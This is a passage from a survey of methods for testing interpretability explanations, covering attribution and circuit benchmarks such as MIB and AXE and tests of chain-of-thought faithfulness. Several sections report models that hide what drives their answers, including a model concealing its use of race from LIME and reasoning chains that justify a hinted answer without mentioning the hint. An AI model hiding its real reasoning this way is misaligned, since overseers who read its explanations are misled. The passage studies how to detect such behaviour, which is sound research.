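They object that comparisons with a reference break the first two rules. Some benchmarks use the weights of a linear model as the reference for every input. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, an explanation gets full marks for order and sign whenever both its scores are positive and the first is larger. The same explanation would also get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98. The reference also ignores the size of the inputs, as the plain gradient does.

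This is a good objection to using weights, or human marks that stay the same for every model, as a reference. It doesn't apply to a database that stores a model and an input in each entry and calculates the reference from both. Deletion tests satisfy the first two rules but break the third because they rely on altered inputs.

Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output on real data. Suppose a lender's model uses race for every real applicant but ignores it for the artificial applicants that LIME creates. LIME would rate race as unimportant, and a deletion test with similar artificial applicants might give the same result. AXE could expose the deception because race would still help predict the model's decisions about real applicants. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected a published attack designed to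 hide a model's use of protected attributes.

But AXE, like observational Shapley values, can give credit to a feature that predicts a model's output without affecting it. If savings always rose and fell with income, an explanation that named savings would score as well as one that named income, even for a model that used only income. A method could also score well on AXE by searching for the features that best predict the output. So far AXE covers only tables of data and yes-or-no predictions.

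### Scoring circuits in ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests claims about internal components, mostly without reference explanations. It uses GPT-2 small and three larger language models: Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The four main tasks are the indirect object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two closely. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two, which had not been closely studied, so that methods couldn't benefit from years of work on the same examples.

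In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections or supplies circuits of several sizes. The tester runs each circuit on an input while replacing everything outside it with activations from an altered input that has a different answer. The score is a faithfulness ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the altered input. N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary", the right answer, is 4 higher than its logit for "John", so m(N) = 4. With every component replaced, the logit for "Mary" is 2 lower, so m(∅) = −2. If m(C) = 2.5, then f = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference. If m(C) were 5.5, f would be 1.25. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower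 the right answer's logit, like the negative name movers in GPT-2.

Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarise the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk,

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR is the area under the curve, so a high value means that the circuits favour the right answer strongly. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a value of 0 means that the circuits favour it exactly as strongly as the model does. Suppose one method's circuits have an f of 1.25 over half the range and 1 over the rest, and another's have 0.75 and 1. Both have a CMD of 0.125, but the first has a CPR of 1.125 and the second 0.875.

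A high CPR can come from circuits that exaggerate a behaviour. One method had a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect object task in Gemma-2, so its circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the model did. CMD is the better measure for an explanation of what the model does, but it gives little weight to small circuits, because those with less than a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the range of sizes. If a method's circuits did nothing with 5% of the connections and worked perfectly with 10% or more, its CMD would still be only about 0.07. People are most likely to understand the smallest circuits, so a method could do very well on CMD without finding one that anybody could understand.

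### Rankings on known and unknown circuits

MIB also includes one small model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained it on a simplified indirect object task, in the same way as the InterpBench models. For this model they report AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. This is the only part of MIB that tests whether a method identifies the mechanism correctly.

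Most of the methods are versions of edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. These versions differ in whether they average the gradients over several points and in what they replace a connection's value with. Exact patching measures each connection's effect by experiment. The learned mask is trained to remove as many connections as possible without changing the output. Information flow routes keep a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without any experiment. The node-based methods score neurons instead of connections.

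| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, high is good) | GPT-2, indirect object (CMD, low is good) | Qwen, indirect object (CMD) | Qwen, multiple choice (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribution, learned replacement | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
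| Attribution, altered-input replacement | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Node-based, averaged | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Node-based | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results disagree most strikingly for exact patching, which did worse than random on the known circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2. Information flow routes tied with attribution averaged over inputs on the known circuit but did much worse than it on every ordinary model, sometimes worse than random. Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution averaged over inputs is the best method overall, but it tied for sixth of ten on the known circuit.

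Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. Across the ten methods in the table, the correlation between the rankings on the known circuit and on GPT-2 is −0.03, or 0.35 if exact patching is left out. The correlation between the known circuit and Qwen is higher, at 0.65 on the indirect object task and 0.55 on multiple choice. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen on the same task is only 0.47, so the ranking on the known circuit matched Qwen's at least as well as the ranking on an ordinary model did. These figures are rough because several of the methods are variants of one another, but success on any one model seems to be a weak guide to success on another, and the figures don't suggest that known circuits are uniquely misleading.

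Choosing a method by its score on the known circuit would have worked reasonably well. The method that scored best there, attribution averaged over activations, was also among the best on most of the ordinary models. Its main weakness was on school science questions in Llama-3.1, where its CMD on the easier set was 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the version averaged over inputs.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scores. With plain attribution, replacing values with those from an altered input beat replacing them with averages in all 11 combinations of ordinary model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test replaces values in the same way. On the known circuit, where the answer key doesn't depend on how values are replaced, averages did slightly better. CMD may therefore partly measure how closely a method resembles the test, as deletion scores do.

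The known-circuit scores have problems too. Random rankings should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but theirs was 0.44, so a gap as small as the one between 0.71 and 0.78 may mean nothing. Exact patching scored 0.28, but reversing its ranking would give 0.72, so it may have picked up real information but put the connections in the wrong order. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it was run on fewer examples, since it's slow, and because it tests each connection on its own. Calculating CMD for the known circuit as well would help. If the methods that did best on CMD differed from those that did best on AUROC even on that model, the choice of measure would explain the disagreement. If they were the same, the difference between models would be the more likely cause.

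### Scoring causal variables

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable from an algorithm that researchers have proposed for the task. For 17 + 25, the proposed algorithm carries a 1 into the tens. Replacing that carry with the 0 from 30 + 47 makes the algorithm return 32 instead of 42. The method passes if copying the features it selected from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 also changes the model's output to 32.

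Distributed alignment search did best overall. It uses the proposed algorithm's outputs to learn a linear map from the activations to the variable. For a variable that records the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, its accuracy averaged 77% over the layers of Gemma-2, compared with 63% for choosing individual neurons and 51% for choosing features of a sparse autoencoder. Across the track, sparse autoencoders were generally no better than neurons, though researchers have put a lot of work into using them to find meaningful features.

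All the methods did badly on the carry variable, scoring at chance for Gemma-2 and not much better for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that linear maps can't recover. A method shouldn't lose points for failing to find a variable that isn't there, but nobody can tell which explanation is right without a reference, which a tester would have for a model compiled from a program.

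In the same experiment, alignment search seemed to find the carry variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 when the two sums differed only in the carry. It had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, because in those sums the digit changed whenever the carry did. The method failed completely with randomly chosen sums. A benchmark with only the first kind of sum would have counted a false explanation as a good one.

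### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to compete on MIB in 2025. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report ten methods from four teams. In the circuit track, one team averaged the scores of several existing methods and got the highest CPR on GPT-2, 2.43. Another kept only connections whose estimated effect had the same sign across different samples of the data. It matched the CMD of the best earlier methods on the indirect object task, but did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. A third team traced whole paths through the network. On a single task, its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen.

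Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. Small gains over earlier methods are hard to interpret, because the scores they list for those methods match the ones Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, while the new entries ran on the private one. None of the new circuit methods has a score for the known circuit, so the only evidence in the results that they find mechanisms more accurately is better CMD or CPR, and neither score tests that directly.

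In the other track, a team extended alignment search with non-linear functions. Average accuracy at finding a city's country in Llama-3.1's activations rose from 58% to 70%, but the carry remained as hard to find as before. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find variables the model doesn't have, a problem that Sutter and colleagues proved in its extreme form, and call for further checks that the model uses the learned features.

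### Faithful circuits that reproduce fewer answers

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores can be used to pick the better of two circuits. They used four tasks in ordinary language models, including the indirect object task, and ten InterpBench models. They compared circuits of the same size, so that neither had the advantage of including more of the network. Their main faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. They then ran the circuits on new prompts and counted how often each gave the same answer as the full model or, for one task, the correct answer. If the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this count, they recorded a "misranking".

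They first made alternative circuits by swapping connections in and out of published or known ones. Misrankings occurred in all 14 tasks, so the score can fail even when no search method is involved. They then ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each task. On the ordinary models, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. The table pools the four methods and shows how the misranking rate changed with the values used to replace everything outside the circuit.

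| Replacement | Ordinary models | Known-mechanism models |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average values | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The first row is the most relevant to MIB because MIB also takes its replacements from other inputs. Misranking was about twice as common on ordinary models as on models with known mechanisms, so researchers who checked a faithfulness score only on known mechanisms would probably trust it too much on ordinary models. Geng and colleagues note that the comparison isn't exact because the tasks and circuits also differed.

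Some misrankings aren't real failures, because which circuit is better can depend on whether we compare answers or probabilities. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 nearly matches these probabilities but changes the answer, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 keeps the answer but overstates the model's confidence. Most of the differences were also small. When the replacement values came from another prompt, the worse circuit matched about one to two percentage points fewer answers on average. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three replacements each, so one point is about three answers in 300, and chance could have decided the ranking of many of these pairs.

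Other failures were much too large for that. One test on a known-mechanism model compared the reference circuit with altered versions of it, replacing everything outside the circuit being tested with zero. In 71.7% of comparisons, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well, by an average of 61 points. When values from another prompt were used instead of zero, this happened in only 1.1% of comparisons on the same model.

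Geng and colleagues suggest that replacing the rest of the network puts the circuit in unfamiliar conditions, and that a circuit can score well by coping with them. To test this, they restored some of the original values outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. But they could try up to 50 sets of values for each pair, so the result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of correct rankings the same search could overturn.

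Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish whether a high score means that a method has recovered the mechanism, since a circuit can match a model's answers without being the part that normally produces them. Their results on the known-mechanism models include likely examples of this. In one, the reference circuit matched the full model's answers 97.78% of the time, while circuits of the same size from the averaged-gradient variant of attribution patching averaged 100%, so those circuits can't be the reference. The reference may be slightly incomplete, or there may be several valid circuits. Either way, someone who chose the explanation that best matched the model's answers would have rejected the mechanism that the model was trained to have.

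### Repairs as a test of explanations

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a ground truth for explanations of ordinary models based on whether they help experts spot errors and whether edits at the places they identify fix those errors. In the system he describes, a doctor could ask why a model suggested a diagnosis. If the explanation exposed a mistake, the doctor would describe the problem, and the system would find the components responsible and edit the model permanently. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

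This standard is useful because a tester can see whether an error has gone without knowing the model's mechanism, and because an explanation that merely sounds convincing may not lead to a working edit. But a repair can succeed even when the explanation is wrong about where the problem was. In the toy loan network, unit B multiplies debt by 3, and the score is 2 × income minus B. Suppose the bank wants debt multiplied by 2 instead. An analyst who wrongly believes that the factor of 3 lies in the connection from B to the score could reduce that connection to two thirds of its original weight. The score would become 2 × income − ⅔ × 3 × debt = 2 × income − 2 × debt, so every decision would be as the bank wanted.

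If an early layer of a language model stores a fact and a later layer passes it on, editing either layer could change the model's answer. Geng and colleagues also cite experiments in which an intervention changed a model's output through a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited place can control the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there or normally used that place to produce the answer.

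Barez's standard also depends on the expert being right. In one of his examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, so the system steers it towards answers that give them more. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency, so the edit could make the model more dangerous even if it did exactly what the doctor asked.

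Repairs would be better evidence if testers compared them with edits elsewhere. If edits of the same size in ten other places fixed the error just as well, the first edit's success would not show where the error came from. Side effects can also help locate the error. Suppose unit B in the loan network also helps set the interest rate. Changing the factor of 3 inside B would alter both the score and the rate, while scaling the connection to the score would change only the score. Barez already wants the system to predict side effects before it makes an edit, to limit the damage. Testers could use the same predictions to check the explanation, by choosing edits whose side effects should differ depending on where the error is.

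## Checking accounts of a model's step-by-step reasoning

Many verified solutions to mathematics problems are available to compare with a model's chain of thought. But verifying a solution shows only that each step follows from the ones before it, not that the model used those steps to reach its answer, so a verified solution isn't a reference explanation.

### Valid steps and actual computations

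A person who adds 8 and 7 on a 12-hour clock gets 15, then subtracts 12 to get 3. The small network that learned clock arithmetic uses waves, which roughly amounts to turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. The sum is 450°, which points in the same direction as 90°, or 3. The person's steps are a valid proof of the answer, but they would be a false description of a network that worked with angles.

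*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small transformers that, unlike that network, write out their steps. They learned arithmetic from examples with one intermediate step, some of which contained errors. When the steps in the training data had few errors, the models' written steps were faithful. Above a certain error rate, changing a written step barely affected the answer, so the models must have been calculating the answer in some other way, probably because a model can predict answers better by ignoring steps that are often wrong.

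Verified solutions are still useful for creating tests. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition based on 180 olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. In one problem, the program takes the three sides of a triangle and finds another length in seven steps. If a model solves the original problem but fails most variants of a given kind, the organisers label the model not robust on that problem. Competitors must predict these labels, ideally from the model's internals.

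The labels therefore come from the model's behaviour, not from a comparison with the mathematicians' steps. A model that used a different valid method would also count as robust. Competitors could predict robustness without identifying any method. In a trial on one model, a classifier that used the model's confidence was right 69% of the time and one that used its activations 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

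### The hint test

A more direct test checks whether a chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its new chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, they count the chain as unfaithful.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias. Researchers have since found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that such models mentioned hints at low rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study,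 which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than similar models without that training. That study tested only one kind of hint, in which the user favours an answer. The two results are compatible, because reasoning models could mention hints at a low rate and still do so more often than other models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small language models. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a line of metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switch left out the hint, and nearly all did when the hint was metadata or black squares. Another language model labelled each chain by whether it mentioned the hint, and its labels matched the researchers' in 80% of the cases they checked. If 80% of the checked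 chains left out the hint, labelling every chain "not mentioned" would have matched just as often.

An example from Angdembay and colleagues shows why these omissions matter. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a maths problem. When given a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the derivation would have no reason to suspect that the model had used a hint.

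### Answers that change by chance

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change without a hint. Suppose researchers add hints to 1,000 questions and 300 answers switch to the hinted option. Of those 300 chains of reasoning, 90 mention the hint and 210 don't, so the omission rate is 70%. The researchers then repeat the 1,000 questions without hints, and 60 answers switch to the same options. So about 60 of the original 300 would probably have switched anyway, which leaves about 240 that the hint changed.

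The corrected omission rate depends on how many of the 60 chance switches mentioned the hint. If none did, the other 240 include all 90 mentions, and the rate is 150/240 = 62.5%. If all 60 did, only 30 of the other 240 mentioned it, and the rate is 210/240 = 87.5%. The correction can therefore raise or lower the rate. It also can't identify which individual answers the hint changed, so it's better suited to comparing models than to labelling a single reasoning chain for a database.

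Chance can account for a large share of the switches. Angdembay and colleagues took maths problems that a model had got wrong and added a hint towards the right answer. They kept the chains that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, 185 of them for Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked the same 185 problems again without a hint, the model solved 59% of them, or about 109. By this estimate, the hint added at most about 76 correct answers. The model failed only 47 of the problems in both of two unhinted reruns. Angdembay and colleagues therefore claim only that the answers differed when the hint was present, not that the model couldn't have solved the problems without it.

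Zaman and Srivastava avoided this kind of randomness in their main test by having the models always choose the most probable next token. But an irrelevant sentence could still change a close decision, so adding a neutral sentence of the same length would be a useful control.

### What an omitted hint leaves open

After these corrections, the test can show that a hint affected some answers and that the chains omitted this. It provides little evidence about whether the chains describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Suppose a model is undecided between B and C, and a hint leads it to examine B more closely. It finds a good argument for B and answers on that basis. The chain omits why the model looked at B again, but it may describe the rest correctly. Another chain could mention the hint and be wrong about everything else.

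Zaman and Srivastava call the first case incompleteness, which they distinguish from unfaithfulness. They argue that a short text has to leave out much of what a network computes. To find out whether the models could have mentioned the hint, they drew 128 answers per question and kept those that switched to the hinted option. If n answers switched and c of their chains mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k randomly chosen chains is

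1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, this is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53.

For the professor hint, one model's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference for metadata and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is consistent with incompleteness. This reading is generous, because a score of 0.9 at k = 16 requires only 13% of chains to mention the hint, if the rate is the same for every question. A user who reads one chain would then miss the hint 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that any particular omission is harmless.

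They also found that a chain can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning it. A model can be given the original question without the hint, together with the chain it wrote when the hint was present. If it still gives the hinted answer, the chain's text alone was enough to produce the switch. But a chain written to justify a predetermined answer would also lead the model to that answer, so this result doesn't rule out rationalisation.

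### Editing the written steps

Other tests change the chain itself and check whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026) uses two of them. Early answering cuts the chain off after each sentence and measures how likely the model is to give its final answer at that point. The filler test replaces the whole chain with dots. In 2023, researchers who studied Claude models also tested rewording the steps and adding mistakes to them.

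The chain of thought for 17 × 6 described earlier adds 60 and 42 to get 102. Suppose a tester changes the 42 to 48 and lets the model continue. If the model answers 108, it used the written number. If it still answers 102, it may have ignored the text or read it and corrected the mistake.

Zaman and Srivastava applied two such tests to chains that had failed the hint test. The first replaces the chain with dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The second trains the model to forget the content of one step, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain changes. In one model, at least half of the eligible chains passed this test. But a chain passes if forgetting any single step changes the answer, so longer chains have more chances to pass.

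The hint test and the editing tests give conflicting results partly because the hint test checks whether the chain leaves out a known influence, while the editing tests measure how much the answer depends on what the chain contains. A chain can fail the hint test and pass the editing tests if it leads to the answer but leaves out why the model chose that answer.

Depending on the text isn't the same as describing the computation, as a common step-removal score shows. For a chain with T steps, the score is

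(1/T) Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|.

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after a three-step chain. Removing each step in turn gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.13. A higher score is supposed to indicate a more faithful chain.

Angdembay and colleagues found the opposite in a collection of chains people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful chains and 0.405 for those that justified an answer after the fact. They suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, so removing one has little effect, while a justification built around a given answer may fail without it. The score was also lower for ordinary correct solutions than for the hinted chains, but this is weaker evidence because the ordinary solutions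 came from problems the model had solved without help.

Errors in the human labels could explain the result of the first comparison. But Angdembay and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, who built chains with a known ground truth and found that related editing tests did worse than chance. A database therefore shouldn't use these scores as reference answers for faithfulness. It could still record them as measures of how much an answer depends on the written steps.

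### Labelled reasoning traces

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the collection with human labels. It contains more than 1,000 chains from four language models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. For unfaithful chains, they also recorded the reason and the steps responsible.

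The experts worked separately, then discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, then checked each other's labels. They discarded the cases they still couldn't agree on. The reported agreement is 0.81 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures describe agreement after the discussions, so they don't show how often two people would reach the same label independently.

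A more serious problem is that the experts had to look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the model's internal reasoning is unobservable. The most common signs were skipped steps (24% of the signs) and selective explanation (20%). But an explanation that skips a step may be accurate, if the model's computation didn't include that step. A flawless derivation written to fit a hint might show none of these signs. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) similarly warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound, because people can see so little of what happens inside a model. Like the human-written reasons discussed earlier, these labels partly measure plausibility.

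Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods, mostly editing tests, scores based on the model's output probabilities, and language models acting as judges. A judge that assessed the whole chain had the highest F1 score in 13 of 16 combinations of model and subject. Its scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.79, compared with 0.10 to 0.47 for random guessing. The judge reads the same text as the experts, so it may have scored highest because it finds the signs they looked for, rather than because it detects what the model computed.

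Correctness also complicates the results, because 69% of the unfaithful chains in the version that Angdembay and colleagues analysed led to wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of several signals on 633 chains. The support score counts the steps that, according to another language model, don't follow from the question and earlier steps.

| Signal that a chain is unfaithful | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
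|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Low step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Many unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Whether the answer was wrong predicted unfaithful reasoning better than any signal except the judge. On wrong answers, none of the other signals was detectably better than chance, and the judge did much worse than on correct ones. A detector can therefore score well overall mostly because it recognises mistakes. Angdembay and colleagues point out that the experts may have known which answers were correct, so part of the link between mistakes and unfaithfulness may come from the labelling.

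The labels have also changed. In the counts that Shen and colleagues published, only 52% of unfaithful chains had wrong answers. At the time of the later analysis, the documentation had some of the label codes reversed, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the results for correct and wrong answers. The maintainers have since corrected it.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a newer detector that converts the model's activations at different layers and stages of the chain into the words they make the model more likely to produce. A classifier then learns which patterns distinguish faithful chains from unfaithful ones. They tested the detector on FaithCoT-Bench's four subjects and on BonaFide, a dataset from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of faithful and unfaithful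 chains labelled correctly, averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1, about nine points better than the best alternative for each model.

This detector could have learned the experts' habits along with the difference they were trying to label. For instance, if activations indicate that an answer is wrong, the detector could use this to predict "unfaithful". Scoring correct and wrong answers separately would help rule that out. Angdembay and colleagues did this with a simpler classifier. On wrong answers, it scored 0.67 with Llama's activations but wasn't detectably better than chance with Qwen's.

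Researchers can avoid human labels by producing unfaithful chains on purpose, but these may differ from the ones that arise naturally. Angdembay and colleagues produced the easiest kind by telling seven models the correct answer and asking for a convincing derivation. Classifiers could distinguish these derivations from ordinary solutions using the models' activations, but they failed on the expert-labelled chains in the two models where the researchers tried this. Classifiers trained on hinted chains did better in one of those two models, Llama, but only on wrong answers.

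### Models trained to explain themselves

Researchers can train a model to give correct explanations instead of checking the ones it already writes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the results of experiments on a model as the correct answers. In one task, the model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those it produces when it reads "Rome is the capital of". A copy of the model has to predict whether the output will change, and to what. In another task, the copy has to predict how the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint.

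The table shows how often three explainers predicted the whole result correctly for Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. The trained copy of Qwen did much better than the trained Llama, which suggests that a model's own internals help it predict its behaviour. In a third task, describing what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, a copy of the slightly older Llama-3-8B did as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage may therefore come from similar internals rather than from any special access a model has to itself.

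These explanations answer narrow questions. A model that correctly predicts the effect of removing a hint has identified an influence on its answer that an ordinary chain of thought often leaves out, but it hasn't described the steps between the question and the answer. The explainer is also a retrained copy of the model it makes predictions about, so its accuracy doesn't show that the original model could explain itself in the same way.

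Errors in the training answers could carry over into the explanations. The hint task leaves little room for error, because the correct answer is what the model does with and without the hint. The activation experiments involve more choices. Li and colleagues averaged the replacement activations over a block of layers and inserted the average into every layer of the block. The training answers correctly record what happened after this edit, but the edit, like ablation, may put the model into an unfamiliar state. An explainer trained on these results learns to predict the effects of that particular edit, so its explanations also depend on how the edit was made.

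The best evidence about errors comes from the feature descriptions, for which the explainer was trained on labels written by another language model. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with the lowest score for agreement with these labels. Only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explainer. In about 44 cases the label was wrong or too vague, and in 11 the automated judge had made a mistake. The rest involved features that were active too rarely to describe well. In one case, the label described a feature as responding to technical terms about computing, while the explainer's description was that it responded to comparisons and contrasts. The explainer's description was correct, because the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than".

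A trained explainer can be more accurate than some of its training data, probably because scattered errors have no pattern to learn. Suppose 1,000 features respond to contrasts, and 200 of them are mislabelled in unrelated ways. The explainer can still learn the right description from the other 800. But if the labelling system calls all 1,000 features "technical terms", the explainer will probably learn that mistake. Comparing its descriptions with more labels from the same system would not reveal the error.

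Li and colleagues also scored descriptions by how well a separate model could use them to predict a feature's activity. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1, slightly higher than the original labels' 43.3. This check is only partly independent, because the researchers had trained the separate model on labels from the same source. It would be better to write new sentences that fit one description but not the other, then measure the feature's activity on them directly.

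### Tasks that require written steps

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought's failure to mention a hint is too little evidence to dismiss it, and that researchers should combine several tests. They don't claim that every chain is faithful. They also note that some researchers who warn against relying on chains of thought alone still consider them useful for monitoring models for undesired behaviour.

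The case for reading a chain is strongest when the model can't do the task without it. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems when it has to answer immediately and 90% when it can write out its steps. Most of its correct answers depend on having written something, so the text is more likely to contain part of the computation. For an easy question, the model may have computed the answer before it starts writing. Results from FaithCoT-Bench partly fit this argument. Adding mistakes to the steps was more useful for detecting unfaithful chains in mathematics, where each step tends to depend on earlier ones, than in subjects that depend more on factual knowledge.

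Even when a model needs to write out steps to reach its answer, the steps may not mean what they appear to mean. The model could use the extra text to continue a calculation that the text doesn't describe. It could also take its answer from a hint and need the written steps to stay consistent with it, as the step-removal results suggest. Testers should therefore check both whether editing a step changes the answer and whether the new answer is the one the edited step implies. If changing 42 to 48 changes the answer from 102 to 108, the model is using the number as the written steps describe. An answer of 95 would show only that the edit affected the model's output. For tasks like this, a database could store the edited steps with the answers they imply and the answers the model gave, which would provide a measured result for each step even though nobody knew the whole computation.
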